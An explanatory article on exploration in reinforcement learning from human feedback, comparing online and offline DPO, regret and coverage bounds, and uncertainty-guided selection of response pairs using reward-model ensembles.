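# Exploration in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with and without a reward model

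## How a language model is fine-tuned on preferences collected during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on judgments of what it does, instead of on a reward that an engineer specified beforehand. Usually, the judgment is which of two answers to the same prompt is better. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups of researchers independently proposed learning from such comparisons in 2011 and called it preference-based reinforcement learning. The name RLHF came later and became widely known through large language models.

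Before preference training, a language model normally goes through pre-training on a very large body of text and then supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In preference training, the model is a *policy*, written π(y|x), which assigns a probability to each response y given a prompt x. Developers keep a copy of the model from before this training as the *reference policy*, π_ref.

### One round of the loop

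In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a nearly minimal version of the online loop. Each training step draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy, has a judge pick the better one, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make the winner more likely relative to the loser. The next step samples from the adjusted policy. They mostly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which updates the policy directly from comparisons. The judge was a large language model, PaLM 2-L, and the policy was the smallest model in the same family. To cancel any bias towards the response that came first in the judge's prompt, they queried the judge with both orders and averaged the results.

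People could act as the judge, but waiting for a person at every step is slow and expensive. Online experiments therefore tend to use a language model or a *reward model*, a separate network trained on comparisons that scores single responses.

The alternative is to collect comparisons once, often on responses that another model wrote, and train on that fixed dataset from start to finish. This is cheap and simple, but the policy changes during training, and after a few thousand updates it may be writing responses unlike any the judges saw. In Guo and colleagues' summarization runs, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model fell sharply around step 3,500. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after step 4,000. When human raters compared the best model from each run, the online one won 64% of the time, lost 8%, and tied the rest.

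Some of that gap may be due to the judge, because the offline run learned from existing human labels and the online run from a large model's labels. Controlled experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) give this some support. They showed that a key reason repeated rounds of DPO beat the offline version is that they use an explicit preference model.

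In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test by varying how often the model generating the responses was updated to match the model in training, from never (offline DPO) to every step (online DPO). For chat prompts, they used one reward model to score several responses per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, online DPO scored 56.6% higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval and 45.6% higher on Arena-Hard, in relative terms and averaged over two graders. Both are chat benchmarks graded by a language model. The gap was smaller on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where online DPO got 58.7% correct on the Math500 test and offline DPO got 53.7%.

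So fresh responses help even when the judge stays the same, but they don't have to be perfectly fresh. In the mathematics runs, refreshing every 100 updates did as well as refreshing at every update. For chat, refreshing every 100 updates was unstable, but every 5 or 10 worked.

### From comparisons to a policy

To learn from comparisons, one needs some assumption about where they come from. The standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Each response has a score r(x,y), its reward, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference in scores:

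P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so rewards can be inferred from comparisons only up to a constant for each prompt.

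Training then aims at a high reward without straying too far from the reference policy. The *KL-penalized objective* puts this as

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and the policy's own responses, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. The weight β sets the price of departing from the reference policy. A small β permits large departures. The charge has a practical purpose, because a learned reward is accurate only near the responses that taught it, and because a policy that chases reward alone collapses onto a few high-scoring answers.

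In the classic pipeline, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then maximize J by reinforcement learning. There is also an exact solution on paper:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. For each prompt it becomes J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π⋆.

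Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it sums over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z term cancels in the difference. Replace the unknown π⋆ with the policy in training, π_θ, write y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, and take the negative log-likelihood. The result is the DPO loss for one comparison:

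L = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the policy's *implicit reward*. Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The update is larger the more the implicit rewards favor the loser, and close to zero when they already favor the winner by a wide margin.

A small example makes the formulas concrete. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses.

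| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Implicit reward at that optimum (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −1.06 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

At β = 0.5, the unnormalized weights are 0.6, 0.3·e² = 2.22 and 0.1·e⁴ = 5.46, which sum to Z = 8.28. Halving β raises C from a close second place to two thirds of all responses. Every implicit reward is lower than the true reward by β log Z = 1.06, so the differences between implicit rewards exactly match the true differences. Before training, when the policy still equals the reference policy, all implicit rewards are zero. The loss on any pair is then log 2, or 0.69, because each response is assigned a probability of 0.5 of being preferred.

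If the dataset holds only comparisons of A with B, the loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities, which should be 3.7 to 1 in favour of B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.21, 0.79 and 0 has that ratio, and so does one that gives them 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. The data therefore don't determine the probability of C, which depends on how the optimization happens to proceed. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, present the extreme case, in which the reference policy never produces the third response. DPO can still shift any share of probability onto that response, while the KL-penalized objective forbids this. They conclude that DPO is a poor choice when the dataset covers the possible answers badly, and mention collecting comparisons online as a possible remedy.

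### Regret, sample complexity and the exploration problem

Once the policy generates its own training data, its mistakes during training matter as well as its final quality. *Regret* adds them up. For policies π₁ to π_T over T rounds,

Regret(T) = Σ (J(π⋆) − J(π_t)), summed over t = 1 to T.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) uses this definition, with η for 1/β. A policy π is *ε-optimal* if J(π⋆) − J(π) is at most ε, and *sample complexity* is the number of comparisons a method needs to reach such a policy.

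Regret bounds convert into sample complexity bounds, because the best of the T policies falls short by no more than the average shortfall. If regret grows like √T, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, so about 1/ε² rounds are enough to reduce it to ε. This is called online-to-batch conversion, and *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) relies on it.

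Online training may also do better because it needs fewer comparisons to reach a given accuracy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures *coverage* by a number C, which is large when policies as far from the target as the starting policy rarely produce pairs of responses that differ in the ways that matter under the target policy. In the worst case, a learner restricted to comparisons of the starting policy's responses needs on the order of C/ε² of them to get its parameters within ε of the target. Online DPO with large enough batches needs about C·log(1/ε), because each batch moves the policy closer to the target and so makes the next batch more informative. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 4.6C comparisons instead of 10,000C.

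The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly and that the policy has a simple log-linear form, so we shouldn't expect such ratios in practice. C appears in both formulas and can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target. Each batch has to be at least about as large as C. With online collection, refinement takes little data, but only after good responses have appeared in the samples.

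An example with two responses is enough to show the *exploration problem*. Let A have reward 0 and reference probability 0.9999, and let B have reward 1 and reference probability 0.0001. The policy learns only from pairs that contain both, because comparing a response with itself gives a loss of log 2 whatever the policy is. Such a pair comes up about once in 5,000 rounds, so the policy has an 82% chance of being unchanged after 1,000 rounds.

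The loss from staying put depends on β, the strength of the penalty. At β = 1, the best policy picks B only 0.03% of the time, and the loss is a negligible 0.00007 per round. At β = 0.1, it picks B 69% of the time and the loss is 0.12 per round. At β = 0.05, it picks B almost always and the loss is 0.54. When the penalty is weak, the best policy can favor a response that the current policy almost never samples.

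Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, use the term *passive exploration* for comparing whatever responses the current policy happens to produce. They prove, with a two-response example, that online DPO can need a number of rounds exponential in 1/β when it explores this way. *Active exploration* instead chooses responses whose comparison should be informative. Passive exploration can get worse during training because policies tend to produce less varied responses. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of how varied its output is, dropped substantially in their online mathematics runs, though less so in chat.

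### What "without a reward model" can mean

Many papers in this area describe their methods as training without a reward model. That description does not always mean the same thing, and an argument against one version often does not apply to another.

DPO and related methods train no separate reward network, but they still assume that a reward exists and represent it implicitly through the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model can be written as β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO also removes the reinforcement-learning stage, but if people's preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, it has the same error as an ordinary reward model. A system trained with DPO may still use a reward model to label preferences, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs. Guo and colleagues avoided this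 by querying a language model for each comparison.

**No reward is assumed.** A group of judges may on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores reproduces a circle. What remains is the preference function itself, the chance that one response beats another. Training then looks for the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that wins. (Without the KL penalty, the solution is the minimax winner, a policy that no other beats more than half the time.) With the penalty, the equilibrium has a familiar shape:

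π⋆(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π⋆ | x)/β).

The probability of beating a response drawn from π⋆ replaces the reward. Since π⋆ now appears on both sides, the equation must be solved for π⋆ and no longer gives it directly. Wang and colleagues also define regret differently, as how far the value of each round's policy against its toughest opponent falls below the value of the game. Methods of this type may still train a judge. Nash learning from human feedback, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, begins by fitting a network that predicts which of two responses wins.

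**No reward is estimated.** A reward may well exist, but the learner neither fits it nor encodes it in the policy. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, generates behaviour from the original and changed policies, and has people compare the two. The share of comparisons that the changed policy wins indicates how much better or worse it is, which approximates the slope of the objective in that direction. Repeating this over many directions gives an update.

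They take this extra trouble because DPO depends on a closed-form expression for the optimal policy. That formula works for text generation, where adding a token to a prompt has only one possible result, but not for multi-step tasks in which the environment responds unpredictably. The method still needs a model of the judges, because converting a share of wins into the size of an improvement requires a known link between the two, such as Bradley-Terry.

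## When sampling from the current model explores too little

Anyone setting up online preference training first has to decide whether to explore deliberately. Sampling from the current policy requires nothing extra, whereas deliberate methods add something to tune or another model to train. The theoretical results seem to conflict. One shows that online DPO can go without improving for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β, while another shows that a learner with no exploration mechanism has regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

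### How online DPO gets stuck

Xie and colleagues prove the negative result using a single prompt with two responses, a good one with reward 1 and a mediocre one with reward ½, so judges prefer the good one 62% of the time. The reference policy produces the good response with probability q = exp(−1/(8β)), which is about 0.2% at β = 0.02.

Online DPO starts at the reference policy and samples two responses per round. Both are mediocre with probability (1−q)², which is at least 1 − 2q. Such a pair carries no information, so the policy stays the same for the next round. After T = 1/(2q) = ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, there is still about a 37% chance that every pair has been mediocre and the policy hasn't changed.

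Throughout this period, the policy is far from optimal. Always giving the good response would receive a reward of 1 minus a penalty of β·log(1/q) = 1/8, for a total of 7/8. The reference policy receives just over ½. The proposition guarantees a shortfall of at least 1/8 whenever β is below about 0.087, and for small β the shortfall is close to 3/8.

At β = 0.02 the stall can last about 260 rounds, and at β = 0.01 about 134,000. A learner that compared the two responses every round would need only about a hundred comparisons to detect a 62% win rate, regardless of β.

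Offline DPO and the versions that collect comparisons in large batches fail on the same example. (A similar lower bound exists for preference games.) But the example is an artificial worst case, in which the learner chooses between only two policies and the responses have nothing in common, so data on one response doesn't help with another. Because a language model generalizes, comparisons between mediocre answers may teach it that judges like worked examples, say, and so raise the probability of a good answer it has never sampled.

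### Coverage and coverability

The example is hard because of where the data come from. The simplest measure of coverage under the reference policy is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration raises the probability of any response:

C_ref = max π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), over policies π, prompts x and responses y.

*Coverability* replaces the reference policy with the best data distribution anyone could choose:

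C_cov = min over μ of max π(y|x)/μ(y|x).

In the two-response example, the optimal policy gives the good response nearly all the probability, so C_ref is about 1/q, which is 518 at β = 0.02 and 268,000 at β = 0.01. If a distribution μ picks each response half the time, the ratio is at most 2, so coverability is at most 2 for every β.

More generally, if the learner is choosing among K policies, no ratio exceeds K under the average of those policies. Coverability is therefore small when the candidate policies are few or similar, even if the reference policy almost never does what the best of them do. For language models, the only automatic bound is the number of possible responses, which is enormous, but the true value may be far lower if policies that share an architecture overlap enough.

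Low coverability means that good data exist, but the learner still has to find them without knowing μ. Xie and colleagues propose XPO, an optimistic variant of DPO. The number of rounds XPO needs scales with coverability, whereas the guarantees for methods that explore passively scale with coverage under the reference policy.

### Why greedy sampling can work under a KL penalty

The positive result is from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and asks for a judgment. It then fits a reward function to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood. The next policy is the optimal KL-penalized policy for that fitted reward, taken at face value. This is *greedy sampling*: the algorithm adds no bonus for uncertainty. With rewards between 0 and 1, and a true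 reward that belongs to the class of N functions being fitted, its regret is at most of order

exp(1/β) · d · log(N·T).

Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new comparison can distinguish reward functions that agree on all earlier comparisons.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the corresponding regret grows like √T. With the KL penalty, it grows more slowly because small mistakes cause little loss. By the formula for J in the previous section, any policy falls short of the best one by β·KL(π ‖ π⋆), which is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the reward. Suppose the best policy splits evenly between two responses at β = 0.1. A learner that misjudges the difference in their rewards by 0.1 loses 0.011 per round, and halving that error to 0.05 reduces the loss to 0.003.

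Estimation error typically shrinks like 1/√t after t comparisons, so the squared error shrinks like 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, the 1/t terms add up to about 10, while the 1/√t terms add up to about 200. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on one response, and a small error can change which response that is, so the loss per round shrinks like 1/√t.

This argument holds only if the reward estimates are accurate on the responses that matter. Exploration normally provides that accuracy, but Wu and colleagues point out that the penalty helps too. The optimal policy for any reward f between 0 and 1 is π_ref·exp(f/β)/Z, and both exp(f/β) and Z lie between 1 and exp(1/β). So no candidate policy can raise or lower a response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β) relative to the reference policy. Every response the reference policy can produce keeps a nonzero probability,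 so the learner will eventually see it.

### How the guarantees depend on β

The exponential factor reappears in how long "eventually" can take. The table compares the lower bound for online DPO with the multiplying factors in two upper bounds, one for greedy sampling and one for an optimistic algorithm.

| β | Rounds online DPO can stall (Xie and colleagues) | Factor for greedy sampling, exp(1/β) | Factor with an optimism bonus, 1/β |
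|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bound does not apply | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | bound does not apply | 22,000 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 490 million | 20 |
| 0.02 | 260 | 5 × 10²¹ | 50 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 100 |

The results do not conflict. Logarithmic regret describes what happens as T grows without limit for a fixed β, while the lower bound describes a fixed number of rounds as β shrinks. The loss in any one round is at most a small constant, so a regret bound much larger than T is uninformative. At β = 0.05, the greedy bound is uninformative for the first several hundred million rounds, so a stall during those rounds would not contradict it.

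Later papers give even larger values for the greedy factor. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists it as (1/β)·exp(2/β). *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives exp(9/β) for preferences that need not come from a reward.

A small change to the two-response example suggests that the exponential in the upper bound reflects a real delay. In this version, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives the good response with probability exp(−7/(8β)). Always giving the good response incurs a penalty of 7/8, so it is still worth 1/8 more than the alternative. The good response can take ½·exp(7/(8β)) rounds to appear, or about 3,200 at β = 0.1. Greedy sampling can take just as long, because it also starts at the reference policy, and until a pair contains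 both responses, the data are equally consistent with the two having the same reward. So β = 0.1 isn't automatically safe, even though it lies outside the range of the original proposition.

The simulations by Wu and colleagues do not test this regime. With six responses and β = 1, greedy sampling and optimism have regret curves of the same shape, with greedy sampling slightly higher. But at β = 1, the best policy changes each response's probability by at most a factor of 2.7, so there is little to discover. Low regret means only that the learner came close to a policy near its starting point.

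Optimism removes the exponential factor. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound of order (1/β)·d·log(N·T) for the KL-UCB algorithm. KL-UCB fits a reward function, adds a bonus that is larger where the reward estimate is less certain, and computes the next policy from the increased rewards. It therefore explores deliberately, although the paper is sometimes cited alongside the greedy result because both bounds are logarithmic in T. KL-UCB also observes a noisy numerical score for each response rather than a comparison between responses. Zhao and colleagues expect the analysis to extend to comparisons but don't work it out.

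Ji and colleagues analyse KL-UCB for a fixed list of K responses, where the bonus for a response tried n times is √(2·log(TK/δ)/n) and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With this bonus, the original two-response example becomes easy. Both responses start with the maximum estimate of 1. The good response keeps that estimate while it is untried, but the mediocre one's estimate falls towards ½ as scores come in. At β = 0.01, with T = 134,000 and δ = 0.05, the policy starts to favour the good response after about 220 samples of the mediocre one.

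They also show that regret is logarithmic only when β is large enough for the number of rounds. If β is at least √(K/T), regret is of order K·log T/β, up to another factor of log T. If β is smaller, regret is of order √(KT), the same as with no penalty. With 100 responses and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is β = 0.1. This threshold falls as the number of rounds grows, so a weaker penalty delays the fast rate but doesn't rule it out. At β = 0.01, reaching the fast rate with 100 responses takes a million rounds.

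### Diverse data instead of a bonus

A learner can also avoid the exponential factor by staying greedy and getting varied data from somewhere else. Lee and colleagues analyse greedy sampling in which the second response comes from a separate exploration policy. They assume that preferences depend on d known features of each response, and that the exploration policy's responses vary in every direction of that feature space. The number C_min measures the variation in the weakest direction. Regret is then at most of order

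(1/β) · d⁴ · (log T)² / C_min,

or of order d²·√(T/C_min) if that is smaller, leaving out further logarithmic factors.

The factor 1/C_min replaces the exponential, so the result depends on its size. In the two-response example, suppose each response has its own feature and the reference policy is the exploration policy. Then C_min equals q, and 1/C_min is again exp(1/(8β)). If the exploration policy instead picks the two responses equally often, 1/C_min is 2. Greedy sampling therefore works well at small β if the diversity comes from another source. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling at several temperatures or from several language models may be enough in practice, but they don't test this on language models.

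Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for online DPO. The fast convergence described in the previous section begins only once a batch is large enough to contain informative responses, and the stall occurs with smaller batches. To overcome the stall, they draw half of each batch from a fixed distribution, chosen before training to make the least certain prediction as certain as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons needed for accuracy ε grows like d/(β²ε²), regardless of how well the reference policy covers the target. This method requires knowing the features and solving an optimization problem for every prompt.

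Their analysis also suggests how to spread a labelling budget over training. The batch size needed to make progress is largest at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the learner needs precision, so smaller batches are enough in between.

### When no available reward fits

All these guarantees assume that the true reward, or the true preference function, is among those the learner can represent. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop that assumption for an optimistic algorithm much like KL-UCB. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward function in the class. They show that regret is at most of order

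(1/β) · [d·log(N·T) + T·ζ²].

The second term grows in proportion to T, so the guarantee now allows a loss of about ζ²/β per round that more data doesn't remove. The guarantee gets weaker as β falls. With ζ = 0.05, the allowed loss is 0.025 at β = 0.1 and 0.25 at β = 0.01. The second figure is probably too pessimistic, since a policy that is optimal for a reward wrong by at most ζ falls short by at most 2ζ, here 0.1.

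This matters when deciding whether to explore, because exploration looks most valuable when β is small. Some of the shortfall at small β may come from a model that cannot represent what judges want, and trying more responses will not fix that. It is uncertain how far the result applies to preference training, because the algorithm receives numerical scores and knows ζ in advance. Hong and colleagues mention a standard way to search over values of ζ, but they leave comparisons to future work.

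### Telling which case applies

The effect of β depends on its size relative to the differences in reward between responses. According to Kim and colleagues, standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If a reward model's scores are spread ten times as widely as the Bradley-Terry rewards, β = 0.1 with those scores permits the same departures from the reference model as β = 0.01 with the Bradley-Terry rewards.

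Suppose a kind of response has advantage Δ over the typical answer and the reference model produces it with probability q. The best policy gives it more than half the probability if Δ is greater than about β·log(1/q). Passive sampling of n responses is likely to miss it if q is well below 1/n. Deliberate exploration can help when both conditions hold, because the response is then worth finding but passive sampling will probably miss it.

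In a run that samples 40,000 responses, a kind of answer that the reference model gives once in 1,000 tries will turn up about 40 times, and ordinary online DPO has a fair chance of learning from it. A kind that the reference model gives once in a million tries will probably never appear. At β = 0.1, the penalty for moving to that rarer answer is 1.4, so it has to beat typical answers about 80% of the time to justify the penalty. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.14, and a win rate of 53% is enough. With the same reference model and sampling budget, exploration can therefore be worthwhile at one setting of β and nearly pointless at another.

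To estimate q, a developer can sample many responses per prompt from the reference model before training and have the judge score them. If good answers appear, sampling more per prompt is probably the easiest improvement. If none appear in 300 samples, q is likely below 1%, but the test can't distinguish one in a thousand from one in a billion. It also gives no information about answers that the developer hasn't thought of and the model hasn't produced.

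A policy's responses can become less diverse during training, as Lanchantin and colleagues observed in mathematics, so diversity needs checking throughout the run. One practical measure is the share of pairs whose two responses differ in substance. If that share falls towards zero while the judge still finds fault with the answers, the comparisons no longer carry information. Raising the temperature or mixing in another model's responses is a simple first remedy. Both make bad answers more common, which wastes some judgments, and neither can be relied on to find an answer that every available model gives only once in a million tries.

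## Using reward uncertainty to choose which responses to compare

A developer who decides to explore deliberately can do so between sampling and labelling. The policy writes more responses than the judge will see, perhaps 16 per prompt, and a selection rule picks the two whose comparison should be most informative. The rule needs some measure of where the current reward estimate might be wrong, so this approach keeps a separate reward model and attaches an uncertainty estimate to it. (Methods such as XPO build exploration into the policy's training loss instead.)

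Selection can only choose from responses the policy generates, but sampling more candidates makes rare responses more likely to appear. If a kind of answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it appears among 16 samples for 1.6% of prompts, compared with 0.2% for two samples.

### Uncertainty that more labels can reduce

A reward model can predict that judges will split evenly between two responses for two reasons. The responses may be equally good, in which case judges will keep splitting evenly however many are asked. Or the training data may contain nothing like these responses, and one of them may be much better. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the randomness in the judges' choices, which more data can't reduce. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, so more labels reduce it.

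A reward model may predict a 50% chance that one response is preferred either because the two are equally good or because it lacks the data to tell which is better. Predicting several labels jointly can distinguish these cases, since two judges labeling the same pair will agree half the time if the responses are equally good and nearly always if one is clearly better. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used joint predictions to check their uncertainty estimates in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. After 40,000 comparisons, reward models with and without uncertainty estimates predicted single labels about equally well, but the model with them was much better at predicting labels jointly.

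The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random weights. Their scores should agree where the comparisons determine the reward and differ elsewhere. Training many full-sized models would take a lot of compute, so the members are normally small networks on top of one shared language model, which turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. An *epistemic neural network* generalizes this idea by taking an extra input, the epistemic index, and varying the index varies the predicted reward. In an ensemble, the index is the member's number.

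Ensembles can be too confident, though. Suppose every comparison so far happens to favour the longer response. Training each member on a different random resample of the data won't help, because every resample has the same pattern. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identified this weakness and proposed adding a fixed random network to each member:

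r_k(x,y) = f_k(x,y) + p_k(x,y).

Training changes f_k but not p_k, the *prior network*. On responses like those in the data, f_k learns to offset p_k's output. Nothing in training makes it do so elsewhere, so the members' scores still differ where there are no data. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a comparison of uncertainty methods, found these prior networks crucial for getting better joint predictions than a plain ensemble gives. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a simpler alternative that penalizes each member for moving away from its own random starting weights.

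### From an ensemble to a pair

*Thompson sampling* draws one ensemble member at random and picks the response it scores highest. When the members differ, successive draws lead to different responses, so the learner explores. As their scores converge, it settles on the best response. A comparison needs a second response, so *double Thompson sampling* draws another member and picks that member's highest-scoring response, repeating the draw if the two responses are the same.

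*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) introduced the two-response version for finding the best of K options from comparisons alone. The method tracks uncertainty about each pairwise win probability, so it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. Its regret provably grows at most like K²·log T, and more slowly in K when one option beats all the others. The versions for language models replace the table of win probabilities with an ensemble of reward functions, because there are too many possible responses to tabulate.

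*Infomax* chooses pairs purely for the information they provide. It computes each ensemble member's predicted probability that one response beats the other, and picks the pair whose probabilities have the highest variance across members.

A small example shows how the rules differ. Four members have scored three responses, which form three possible pairs.

| Member | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C |
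|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Mean | | | | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Variance across members | | | | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.032 |

Infomax compares B with C, where the predictions range from 0.52 to 0.97. Double Thompson sampling always compares A with B, because members 1 and 3 score B highest and members 2 and 4 score A highest. It uses no labels to find out how bad C is, but every member already predicts a close contest between A and B, so the label will be mostly noise. If the four members are equally likely to be right, a label on B and C is expected to give about five times as much information as a label on A and B.

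Infomax differs from a rule based on the variance of the outcome, p(1−p), which is highest for pairs near 50%. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) samples pairs in proportion to this variance. In the example, this rule would give the pair A and B the largest share of labels, about 43%. The rule makes sense when a developer has a short list of options and can repeat each comparison many times, because close contests take more repetitions to settle. It is less suitable when the pairs are individual responses that a judge sees once, because two wordings of the same answer would get the highest possible score.

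Theory is of limited help in choosing among the rules. According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), earlier designs mainly had worst-case guarantees, and the paper's own bound on the number of labels is probably the first that adapts to how hard the particular preferences are to learn.

### Early experiments on language models

Dwaracherla and colleagues showed in 2024 that choosing which pairs to compare could greatly reduce the number of labels needed to improve a reward model. They kept the language model, the small Gemini Nano, fixed and had it write 100 candidate responses per prompt. They used a 10-member ensemble to help choose two candidates for a simulated judge to compare, and updated the ensemble on the resulting labels after every 32 comparisons. They measured progress by comparing the reward model's top choice from 100 new candidates with an ordinary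 Gemini Nano response.

Double Thompson sampling did best. With about a tenth as many labels, it matched the level that random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining the scores of responses that were already clearly poor, such as C in the example. The best of the simpler methods favoured responses with high predicted reward, without estimating uncertainty, but it was still far less efficient than double Thompson sampling.

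In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also updated the language model. Their system, SEA, chooses the first response by Thompson sampling, then adds the candidate whose estimated chance of beating it varies most across the ensemble. In the example, this pairs C with either A or B. The language model learns from the resulting labels and from extra pairs that ensemble members label. They tested SEA on summarization with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With DPO, it needed between a fifth and half as many labels as passive online training to reach the same win rates.

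They also found that the best rule depends on who judges the responses. With live users, both responses should be good, and double Thompson sampling gave the best quality during training. With paid annotators, a bad response does no harm if the label is informative. In that setting, SEA's own rule produced the best final policy, followed by infomax, with double Thompson sampling last. Comparing two equally good answers provides little information and also makes a weak training example for DPO.

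### Google DeepMind's 2026 study

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined pair selection with continual updating of both the reward model and the policy, on a larger scale. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, and used 200,000 training prompts for tasks including writing, coding, mathematics and summarization. They simulated the human judge with a separate reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This model scored both responses, and the winner was drawn at random using the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the scores. They used the same simulated judge to measure each policy's win rate against the starting model on 1,000 separate prompts.

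They compared four procedures:

- **Offline:** collect all comparisons on the starting model's responses, fit a reward model, then train the policy.
- **Periodic:** do the same, but collect new responses from the latest policy after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, and retrain both models from their starting points each time.
- **Online:** update the reward model and the policy after every batch, on randomly chosen pairs.
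- **Information-directed:** update online, but choose the pairs by infomax.

The information-directed version samples 16 responses per prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs, and selects the pair with the highest variance across 100 ensemble members. Each member adds a trained network to a fixed random prior network. Together, the extra networks increase the parameter count by well under 5%. A separate single-estimate reward model guides the policy, so the ensemble affects only which pairs the judge sees.

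One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Before any preference training, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers, so a label would show which one is preferred.

The policy update for a response y, paired with y′, is

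Δθ = (p(y beats y′ | x) − ½ + ε) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) − β · ∇KL(π_anchor ‖ π_θ),

where the reward model supplies p, and the KL term is a sum over the tokens of the response. Leaving ε aside, the first term makes y more likely if the reward model favours it over y′ and less likely otherwise. The anchor is a moving average of the policy's own past parameters. The second term therefore slows the policy down but doesn't tie it to the fixed reference policy, so this β is not the weight in the KL-penalized objective and the bounds in the previous section don't carry over to it.

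For each labelled prompt, the policy trains on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. It then trains on another 64 prompts with no new labels, using the top two and bottom two responses for each. Counting each pair in both orders, 64 labels give 512 policy-gradient terms.

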